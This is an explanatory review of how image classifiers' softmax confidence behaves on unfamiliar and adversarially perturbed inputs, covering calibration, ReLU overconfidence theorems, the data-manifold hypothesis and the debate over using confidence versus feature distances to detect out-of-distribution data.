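# Classifier Confidence Far from the Training Data, and the Data-Manifold Assumption in Robustness Research

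## Classifier confidence, unfamiliar inputs and the data manifold

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort images into a fixed list of classes and assigns a probability to each class. Researchers disagree about what these probabilities should be when an image is unlike any of those examples. Some hold that the classifier should become unsure, others that its uncertainty measures something else. A related argument concerns adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people see no difference, but enough to make a classifier err. One popular explanation is that natural images lie on or near a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel patterns, and that the changes push an image off this surface.

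Suppose a classifier was trained only on photographs of cats and dogs and can answer only "cat" or "dog". It is then given three new images: a photograph of an aeroplane, a pencil sketch of a dog, and a photograph of a dog that an attacker has altered. The attacker changed the pixel values by amounts too small to see, chosen to make the classifier answer "cat".

The aeroplane has no correct label, so the output should ideally be an even split between the two classes, which is the closest the classifier can come to "neither". The sketch does have a correct label, so an even split would lose a useful answer. The altered photograph still shows a dog, so the output should ideally barely change. Classifiers often don't behave this way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cat-dog classifier may label an aeroplane with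 high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum. If a photograph yields a logit of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for "cat". Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, here 0.88. Many papers call it the maximum softmax probability.

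The output depends only on the difference between the logits. Logits of −10 and −12 also give 0.88, so you cannot tell from the output whether both classes scored badly. The exponential also magnifies differences. Logits of 4 and 0 give 0.98, and logits of 10 and 0 give 0.99995. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed many confident errors to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. For one common family of networks, confidence provably approaches 1 under mild conditions as an input is scaled up without limit.

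Softmax probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes. This assumes that no other classes exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. With K classes, confidence is therefore at least 1/K, and a classifier is most unsure at that minimum. The minimum is 0.5 for the cat-dog classifier and 0.1 for a classifier with ten classes.

### Calibration on familiar data

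Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. A bin that holds a fifth of the predictions, with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, adds 0.02 to the error.

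Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was far more confident than it was accurate, while an older 5-layer network was not. Their preferred fix, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T, fitted on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, which lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.88 but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Their conclusion about modern networks needs updating. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that classifiers built on large pretrained "foundation" models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

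Good calibration on familiar data does not determine how a classifier behaves on unfamiliar data. Calibration is defined as an average over the distribution that produces the data, so an image that this distribution never produces does not affect it. A cat-dog classifier could therefore be perfectly calibrated on pet photographs and give an image of an aeroplane any confidence from 0.5 to 1. It could not be calibrated on aeroplanes, because both of its possible answers are wrong. Calibration would require a confidence of 0, and the classifier's confidence cannot drop below 0.5.

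Sketches are easier to assess because each has a correct label, so one can compare confidence with accuracy. The two tend to match poorly. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration error grows as the test images become more corrupted. Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods that improved calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones.

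### Kinds of shift and how to score a detector

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The two main kinds of difference are covariate shift and semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The dog sketch is an example. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to no known class, as with the aeroplane. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a sketch of an aeroplane would involve both.

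Researchers disagree on whether the sketch is OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, keep covariate-shifted images in the in-distribution group because a blurry dog is still a dog. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs that look very different from the training dogs as OOD, including dogs of missing breeds. A detector that flags the sketch is therefore correct only by Valdenegro-Toro's definition. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also class adversarial examples as covariate shift. They note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a classifier generalises and semantic shift to test whether it detects new classes. Using OOD for both kinds of shift causes little trouble as long as one says which is meant.

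Semantic shifts also vary in difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly don't. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox is near and an aeroplane is far. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird, frog and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues treat two other collections of object photographs as near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD. With the 1,000 classes of the larger ImageNet collection, they could no longer separate near from far by meaning, so they used how well existing detectors performed. "Near" in that benchmark therefore means "hard to detect" rather than strictly "close to the training data".

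A detector gives each input a score and accepts those above a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. The AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so confidence can be a useful score even when it is far too high on out-of-distribution inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the noise received 91% confidence on average, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher.

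FPR@95 measures a detector at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold. A detector can have a high AUROC and still do badly on FPR@95. If a tenth of the pet photographs score below every aeroplane and the rest score above every aeroplane, the AUROC is 0.90, but the detector has to accept every aeroplane in order to accept 95% of the pets, so FPR@95 is 100%. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as the positive class. This leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR@95 becomes the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs.

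### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimisation, so that a classifier gets it wrong while people see no change of class. Researchers most often limit the change with a max-norm bound, written ε, which caps how much any single value in the image can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual bound is 8/255, so each value may move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

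*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a quick way to find such changes. The attacker computes how a small change in each value would affect the classifier's error, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the error. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small to see.

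Small changes to the input values are enough because their effects add up. A network computes weighted sums of its inputs. If each of 3,072 values changes by 8/255 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the sum increases by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

### The manifold hypothesis

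The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) quotes Cayton's 2005 formulation that "the dimensionality of many data sets is only artificially high". A bedsheet hanging in a room is a similar surface. The room has three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate an ant on the sheet, however the sheet folds. The sheet also has almost no volume, so a point chosen at random in the room will almost never lie on it.

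Images lie in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which is 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to expect natural images to form a lower-dimensional manifold in this space. Natural images are sparse, since filling in pixels at random would never produce one. They also connect smoothly, since a natural image can always be deformed slightly into another, as happens between successive film frames of a walking dog. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) adds that the manifold must be curved, because the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally, and published estimates for image collections are orders of magnitude below the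 number of pixels.

In its strict form, the hypothesis is that all the data lie exactly on the surface, or on a union of several surfaces, so a little camera noise is enough to take a dog photograph off it. The loose form requires only that most of the data lie close to the surface. This is easier to believe, but it doesn't specify how far away an image must be to count as "off" the surface.

### Off the manifold, improbable, or from another source

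Discussions of unfamiliar inputs often conflate lying off the manifold, having low probability density, and coming from a different distribution. Density is probability per unit of volume, and an input's density doesn't necessarily indicate whether it lies off the manifold or comes from a different distribution.

Even in one dimension, a point's density under the training distribution does not reliably show whether the point came from that distribution. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD data follow an identical curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A point at −3 has low density under the training distribution, but its density under the OOD distribution is some 3,000 times lower, so its rarity in the training data is no evidence that it is OOD. A point drawn from the OOD distribution can also fall at 0.5, where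 the training density is close to its peak.

In many dimensions, a distribution's densest point can be one that practically never occurs. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) centre a bell-shaped distribution on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it, because there is so little volume near the centre that samples fall in a thin shell around it. With 3,072 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that on the shell.

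Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that a similar effect was behind a known puzzle. Glow, an image-generating model that can compute the density of an image, gave photographs of house numbers higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, but never generated a house number. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain this in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* with a construction that can be pictured using the bedsheet in the room. Suppose a model places 999 of every 1,000 samples on the sheet and one on a thread elsewhere in the room. If the sheet is one unit across, the thread is one unit long and both are a ten-thousandth of a unit thick, the density on the thread is about ten times that on the sheet, because the thread has a far smaller volume. A point on the thread therefore has high density even though it is off the training manifold.

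An input can lie on the data manifold and still be rare under the training distribution or come from a different one. A photograph of a very rare dog breed, taken like all the others, lies on the manifold in a region of low density. Pictures from a shelter that takes in nine dogs for every cat may follow a different distribution from the training set, even though each picture alone would have fitted in. Whether the aeroplane is on the manifold depends on which manifold is meant, because it lies on the manifold of natural photographs but not on the part that cats and dogs occupy.

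Two disputes follow. The first is over whether a classifier should lose confidence away from its training data. Valdenegro-Toro expects it to, while Li and colleagues argue that doubt between known labels is the wrong way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The second is over how much the manifold explains. The classifier may misclassify the altered dog photograph because the image has left the surface of natural images, or classifiers may make the same kind of error on that surface too.

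## The case for low confidence far from the training data

Researchers who want classifiers to be unsure on unfamiliar inputs mostly argue from how predictions are used. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) write that a classifier "should know when it does not know", meaning that it should not make high-confidence predictions far from its training data. They call this "a minimal requirement for any classifier". On such inputs, a self-driving car should turn to other sensors, and a medical diagnosis system should bring in a human doctor.

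Low confidence matters in these systems because it triggers the fallback. Suppose that a doctor's check counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong diagnosis as a loss of 20. If the confidence c is calibrated, acting without the doctor has an average loss of 20 × (1 − c). This is more than 1 when c is below 0.95, so the system should call the doctor below that threshold and act alone above it. If a patient has a disease that was absent from the training data, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, but the system will still act alone if the classifier gives one of them a confidence of 0.99. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) also use the example of an unseen disease in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and warn that it could lead to fatal treatment decisions.

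Amodei and colleagues (2016) generalise this demand in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. They compare a trained system to a person flying an aeroplane for the first time, who needs the key skill of recognising their own ignorance. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. They set two goals for a system that meets a new distribution: it should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask people for help. Low confidence serves only the second goal, since a cat-dog classifier that labels every pencil sketch correctly has no reason to be unsure about sketches.

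Amodei and colleagues point out that a system can't always ask a person for help, because there may be no time or, when the output is complicated, it may be unclear what to ask. The system could instead switch to a conservative policy or collect better information, as when a robot in a noisy room moves closer to the speaker. In either case, it has to detect the problem first.

Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, note that developers usually let a classifier process any input that fits its input layer, although they can expect it to work only on inputs like the training data. They propose "admission control", a term borrowed from computer security, to check whether a given input and prediction are acceptable. If they are not, the system can withhold the prediction, and the developers can collect and label more data of that kind. Such a check would help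 in an example from Ulmer and Cinà's *Know Your Limits* (2020), where a hospital algorithm that predicts complications becomes less reliable as the patients or protocols change. The hospital may notice only much later, after patients have been harmed. A drop in confidence could alert the hospital before anyone knows the outcomes.

All of this shows why a system needs some warning signal, but not yet why that signal should be the classifier's confidence, which critics say measures something else.

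### Confidence as a weighted average

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, give a probabilistic reason for putting the warning into the confidence itself. They assume that each input x comes either from the in-distribution, with prior probability p(in), or from some out-distribution, with prior probability p(out) = 1 − p(in). The probability of class y is then an average over the two possibilities:

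p(y|x) = p(y|x,in) p(in|x) + p(y|x,out) p(out|x)

Bayes' rule supplies the weights. The probability that x is in-distribution is p(in|x) = p(x|in) p(in) / p(x), where p(x|in) is the density of the in-distribution at x and p(x) = p(x|in) p(in) + p(x|out) p(out). What remains is p(y|x,out), the probability of a class given that the input came from elsewhere. Meinke and Hein set it to 1/K for each of the K classes, since such inputs typically have nothing to do with the task. The result is:

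p(y|x) = [p(y|x,in) p(x|in) p(in) + (1/K) p(x|out) p(out)] / p(x)

Suppose a ten-class classifier's own confidence, p(y|x,in), is 0.99, and the in- and out-distributions have equal priors. If the in-distribution's density at x is 100 times the out-distribution's, the weights are 100/101 and 1/101, and the combined confidence is (100 × 0.99 + 0.1) / 101, or about 0.98. If the densities are equal, the combined confidence is 0.545. If the ratio is 1 to 100, it is (0.99 + 100 × 0.1) / 101, or about 0.11, which is close to the minimum of 0.1.

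The averaging never changes which class ranks first, because it adds the same amount to every class. So a dog sketch that the classifier labels correctly keeps its label and loses only confidence. If the system defers to a human at low confidence, the drawback is that someone has to check a label that was already correct.

Confidence also depends on the priors, which Meinke and Hein combine into a single number, λ = p(out) / p(in). They say λ should in principle reflect how harmful overconfident predictions are, but they use λ = 1 in their experiments. At a density ratio of 100 to 1, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.91.

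Bitterwolf and colleagues consider a classifier that learns from labelled images as usual and also learns to give equal probability to every class on a set of OOD images. They prove that the best possible output under this training is the weighted average above. Real training may approach this ideal very slowly, but the result means the formula is more than a convenient way to combine two models.

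The argument's weak point is the 1/K term, which suits the aeroplane but not the sketch, because the sketch has a correct label regardless of its source. The formula therefore supports low confidence under semantic shift, but it does so under covariate shift only if one expects what the classifier learned to stop applying there.

### The choice of out-distribution

The formula also needs a density p(x|out), which the training data doesn't determine. Meinke and Hein mention uniform noise, which assumes as little as possible about images, and a Gaussian for inputs without a fixed range. But they use 80 Million Tiny Images, a very large collection of small pictures, as a stand-in for all possible images.

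The choice of out-distribution can determine whether high confidence is justified. Suppose a cat-dog classifier labels a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" with a confidence of 0.99. Suppose also that the photograph's density under the distribution of pet photographs is 1,000 times its density under uniform noise, because it is smooth and coherent, but a thousandth of its density under a broad collection of photographs. With equal priors, the formula leaves the confidence at 0.99 if the out-distribution is noise, but lowers it to 0.50, the minimum for two classes, if the out-distribution is the broad collection.

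When the out-distribution is uniform noise, which has the same density everywhere, p(in|x) depends only on the density of the training distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by p(in|x) is then equivalent to ranking them by that density. Ranking by density failed when Glow assigned images of house numbers a higher density than its own training images. Bitterwolf and colleagues find the failure unsurprising, since a model learns little about other natural images by learning to tell some classes of them from noise.

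*GradPCA* (2025), a paper on OOD detection, raises the more basic objection that for any detector and any in-distribution, some out-distribution exists on which the detector does no better than guessing. It also argues that the out-distribution should not affect the verdict on an image, because whether the classifier labels that image correctly depends only on the image and the classifier. *GradPCA* instead proposes defining the in-distribution as the inputs that the classifier can label correctly, and treating everything else as beyond the classifier's competence. A sketch that the classifier gets right would then count as in-distribution. The difficulty is finding out, without labels, which inputs the classifier gets right.

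The choice matters less for inputs that are far away, which are the only ones the minimal requirement covers. Meinke and Hein model both densities as sums of bell-shaped curves. They prove that if every curve in the out-model is wider than every curve in the in-model, the combined confidence tends to 1/K as the distance from the training data grows. For example, each model could be a single curve centred on 0, with standard deviation 1 for the in-distribution and 2 for the out-distribution. The density ratio is then 2 at the centre and about 0.005 at a distance of 4, where ten classes and equal priors give a confidence of 0.104. Swapping the widths breaks the guarantee, raising the ratio at 4 to about 200 and the confidence to 0.99.

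*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) supports the restriction to distant inputs. OOD detection is not always learnable, even when the training and OOD distributions never produce the same input, but it is learnable when a fixed minimum distance separates them.

### Why ReLU networks violate the requirement

Hein and colleagues want classifiers to have low confidence far from the training data, but they proved that a large family of ordinary networks does the opposite. The result covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. For almost any input x, multiplying its values by a growing number t makes the network's confidence in some class tend to 1.

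The proof starts from the fact that every ReLU is either on or off for a given input. For a fixed on-off pattern, each layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row per class and a has one constant per class. Inputs with the same pattern share the same formula and form a region. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

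The second step is to follow the points tx along a ray from the origin as t grows. Each region is the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality per unit, so it is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

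Once tx enters that last region, a single linear formula applies for all larger t. The logit of class k is t(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V, so it changes linearly with t at slope vₖ · x. If one class has a larger slope than all the others, its lead over each of them grows without limit as t increases. Two classes with different rows have equal slopes only if x lies on a particular hyperplane, and a finite number of hyperplanes has zero volume, so the result holds for "almost any" input.

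The last step is to apply the softmax. Dividing its numerator and denominator by the exponential of the largest logit gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes and each gap is the largest logit minus that class's logit. As the gaps grow, every term in the sum tends to 0, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose an input to the cat-dog classifier is in the outermost region, where the "dog" score exceeds the "cat" score by 0.5t − 1. At t = 4 the gap is 1, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The confidence rises to 0.993 at t = 12, where the gap is 5, and to 0.99995 at t = 22, where the gap is 10. The classifier has no training images that far out, and its confidence rises only because the gap keeps growing linearly with t.

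Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after division by T. With T = 10, confidence in the example rises more slowly, reaching 0.73 at t = 22, 0.993 at t = 102 and 0.99995 at t = 202, but its limit is still 1. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option doesn't help either. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs never applies, because the confidence is high. An extra "none of these" class in an otherwise ordinary network has a logit that is also a straight line in t, and nothing ensures that its slope is the steepest. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by making the extra logit grow with the square of the network's internal features, so that it eventually overtakes the others.

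One could also use a measure of uncertainty other than confidence. Ulmer and Cinà examined several, including the entropy of the predicted probabilities and the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. They let a single feature grow, such as one value in a patient's record, and assumed that every feature affects every logit in the outer regions. Each measure then converges to a fixed level. This conclusion is weaker than Hein and colleagues', because a fixed level of uncertainty can be high. If half of an ensemble becomes certain of "cat" and the other half of "dog", the average probability of each stays at 0.5. But nothing makes the uncertainty approach its maximum as the input moves away from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that averaging over plausible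 weights can remove the overconfidence, though Rashid and colleagues note that it does not guarantee the ideal confidence far away.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region. If two classes share the highest slope, the gap between their outputs stays constant and the confidence need not approach 1. Hein and colleagues find it "hardly imaginable" that this happens in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. A violation would affect only the region where it occurs.

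Very small networks can produce a constant output. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks with one hidden layer to reproduce the curve x². They used the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models. In 14 of the networks the output kept growing in both directions, which shows that this growth is not specific to the ReLU. In the other, every input weight was positive, so all the units switched off as x became very negative and the output levelled off at a constant. One network with 64 units, trained between −3 and 3, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. The correct value at both is 40,000, so the network had continued in a nearly straight line instead of following the curve. These networks predict numbers rather than classes, and Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about unbounded growth to such networks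 without normalisation layers.

Normalisation is a more important exception in practice. Layer normalisation rescales the values within a layer, separately for each input, to a standard average and spread. Rashid and colleagues show that confidence can tend to 1 only if the leading logit's margin grows without limit, and they conclude that the theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation because their logits stay bounded. Batch normalisation, which takes its averages from the training data, doesn't bound the logits in this way. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks that predict a number, a single layer normalisation anywhere keeps the expected output within fixed bounds, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without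 limit.

A classifier with bounded outputs can still be very confident, however. If the gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits levels off at 10, the confidence levels off at 0.99995. With layer normalisation, the proof that confidence tends to 1 no longer applies, but the classifier may still fail the minimal requirement.

The theorem's main limit for images is that it requires inputs that can grow without bound, while pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can only double before it leaves that range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. On noise images, their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 8.1, which takes most pixels out of range. The theorem applies more directly to data without a fixed upper limit, such as a laboratory result entered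 in the wrong unit. For valid images, it shows that nothing in a ReLU network's design forces confidence down away from the data, and researchers have to measure how high the confidence actually is.

### Networks that meet the requirement

Hein and colleagues also show that some classifiers do become unsure far away. A radial-basis network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training points:

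fₖ(x) = the sum over training points xₗ of αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The weight αₖₗ determines how strongly training point l counts for or against class k, and γ determines how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from all the training points, every exponential is close to 0, so every logit is also close to 0. Because the logits are nearly equal, each class gets a probability close to 1/K.

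Their second theorem says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all training points, and let A be the largest such total. The gap between two logits can then be at most A exp(−γr²). If this is no more than log(1 + Kε), no ratio between two of the softmax's exponentials exceeds 1 + Kε, and every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. Solving for the distance gives the condition:

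r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

If K = 10, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and A = 100, then log(1 + Kε) = log 1.1 = 0.0953. Dividing A by this gives 1,049, whose logarithm is 6.96. The square root of 6.96 is 2.64, so every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance beyond 2.64. Larger weights increase this distance only slightly, to 3.40 when A = 10,000.

The value of γ matters much more. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.05 in each of their 3,072 values are 2.8 apart, so with γ = 1 the network would be unsure about almost any new photograph, including one of an ordinary dog. With γ = 0.01 the guarantee starts at a distance of 26.4. Uniform noise typically lies only about 16 from a plain grey image, so the guarantee might not cover even noise. The value chosen between these two determines what counts as far, much as the choice of p(x|out) does in the weighted average. The guarantee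 also relies on pixel-by-pixel distance, which Meinke and Hein consider a relatively poor way to compare images. By that measure, a pencil sketch of a dog on white paper can be farther from the training photographs than a picture of an aeroplane is.

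## The case against using a classifier's confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues doubt that a network's confidence is the right warning signal, whether or not the network meets Hein and colleagues' requirement. A classifier's probabilities measure how well each known label fits compared with the other known labels, not whether the image came from the same source as the training data. Training a network only to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn the features that would reveal an image's source.

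### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label is correct, from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input is in-distribution. The two can differ even in a perfect classifier. If a classifier's only labels are "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a cat and a dog fits both equally well, so the ideal output is an even split. An even split is also the ideal output for a photograph of an aeroplane, which fits neither label. Confidence is 0.5 in both cases, so no threshold on it can accept the photograph of the pets and reject the one of the aeroplane.

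Many ImageNet photographs show several of the dataset's 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000. Scores based on the logits, including confidence, separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same scores do better on unambiguous photographs, which the comparison leaves out, so the 0.6 applies only to the hardest part of the task.

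Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty does little harm in a system that calls a doctor whenever confidence is low, since a doctor should review both ambiguous scans and scans showing an unknown disease. It does more harm when the two need different responses, for example when a hospital wants to collect cases of the unknown disease.

Flagging by confidence fails when a classifier is highly confident on an unfamiliar input, and Li and colleagues found that this happens often. They tested 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, nature photographs and textures. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the networks also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones (the FPR@95). Three other scores computed from the logits also averaged over 60%. On photographs of striped patterns, all four scores did about as well as chance. ImageNet's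 classes include zebras and tigers, so stripes may be strong evidence for a known label.

A much smaller network shows the same problem. Li and colleagues trained it to tell cars from trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs "truck", with confidences that overlapped entirely with those it gave real trucks.

### Why a good classifier should be confident about the sketch

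Under covariate shift, high confidence can be correct. A classifier that has learned what dogs look like should be confident about a sketch of a dog. Developers encourage this by training on cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each image, so that such changes stop affecting the output. They also use convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the whole image, so that the dog's position matters less. Li and colleagues conclude that using the output to detect covariate shift is "directly at odds" with designing a model to generalise.

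A classifier that handled sketches perfectly would be as confident on them as on photographs. Its confidence would then detect sketches no better than chance, because the classifier handled them so well. Training a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images can also reduce its accuracy on shifted ones.

One of Li and colleagues' examples supports this argument better than it supports their claim that detection failed. They took BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs written from image captions. FPR@95 was at least 95%, so the uncertainty scores did no better than chance at telling the caption pairs from familiar ones. But the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift. High confidence is therefore a fault only where BART's answers are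 wrong.

### Distance in feature space

A detector can ignore the probabilities and look at the features instead. These are the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer passes to the final layer, which computes the logits from them. The best-known feature score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class, in units of how much the features normally vary. To compute it, one averages the training images' features within each class c to get a mean μ_c, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The squared distance of an image with features h is:

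d²(h) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the mean for "cat" is (0, 0). An image at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 3²/1² = 9 from the mean, and an image at (0, 10) has a squared distance of 10²/10² = 1. The second image is farther away in ordinary distance but less unusual, because the second feature often varies that much.

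Li and colleagues describe two ways this score fails. First, the network may not have learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained an 18-layer network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not required the network to separate them. Confidence can't help here either, since the network computes its logits from the same features.

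The second failure occurs when the useful features exist but are lost among many others. In a network with 512 unrelated features that follow bell curves, the squared distance of a familiar image averages about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If an unfamiliar image differs only by a shift of 4 standard deviations in one feature, its squared distance rises by about 16. That is half the standard deviation for familiar images, so the change is easy to miss. If one knew which 32 features to keep, the standard deviation would be only 8, and the same rise would stand out.

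To measure how much error each failure causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both in-distribution and OOD features. A real detector can't do this because it doesn't have the OOD images in advance. They count the oracle's remaining error on new images as irreducible. Suppose the oracle's AUROC is 0.95, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance's is 0.78, and a version restricted to the most useful directions reaches 0.90. The ordinary distance's total error of 0.22 then consists of 0.05 that is irreducible, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.05 from other causes.

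For four networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs, so choosing the best directions requires knowing what kind of OOD images the network will receive.

Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a family of networks pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. Even the largest had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Their claim that no detector can remove this error is too strong, because a linear oracle can separate two groups only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might find differences it misses. The 5% is better read as an estimate of what these features lack. The gap between the oracle and real detectors is firmer evidence, because it shows that the features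 contain information that the detectors fail to use.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports similar gaps in other kinds of data and relates them to Li and colleagues' argument. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. A faulty test can also make a detector appear to fail. One detector scored 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance, because its training data included office memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the detector, the score rose to 0.911. This fault can't explain the result for dogs, because Li and colleagues had left dogs out of training.

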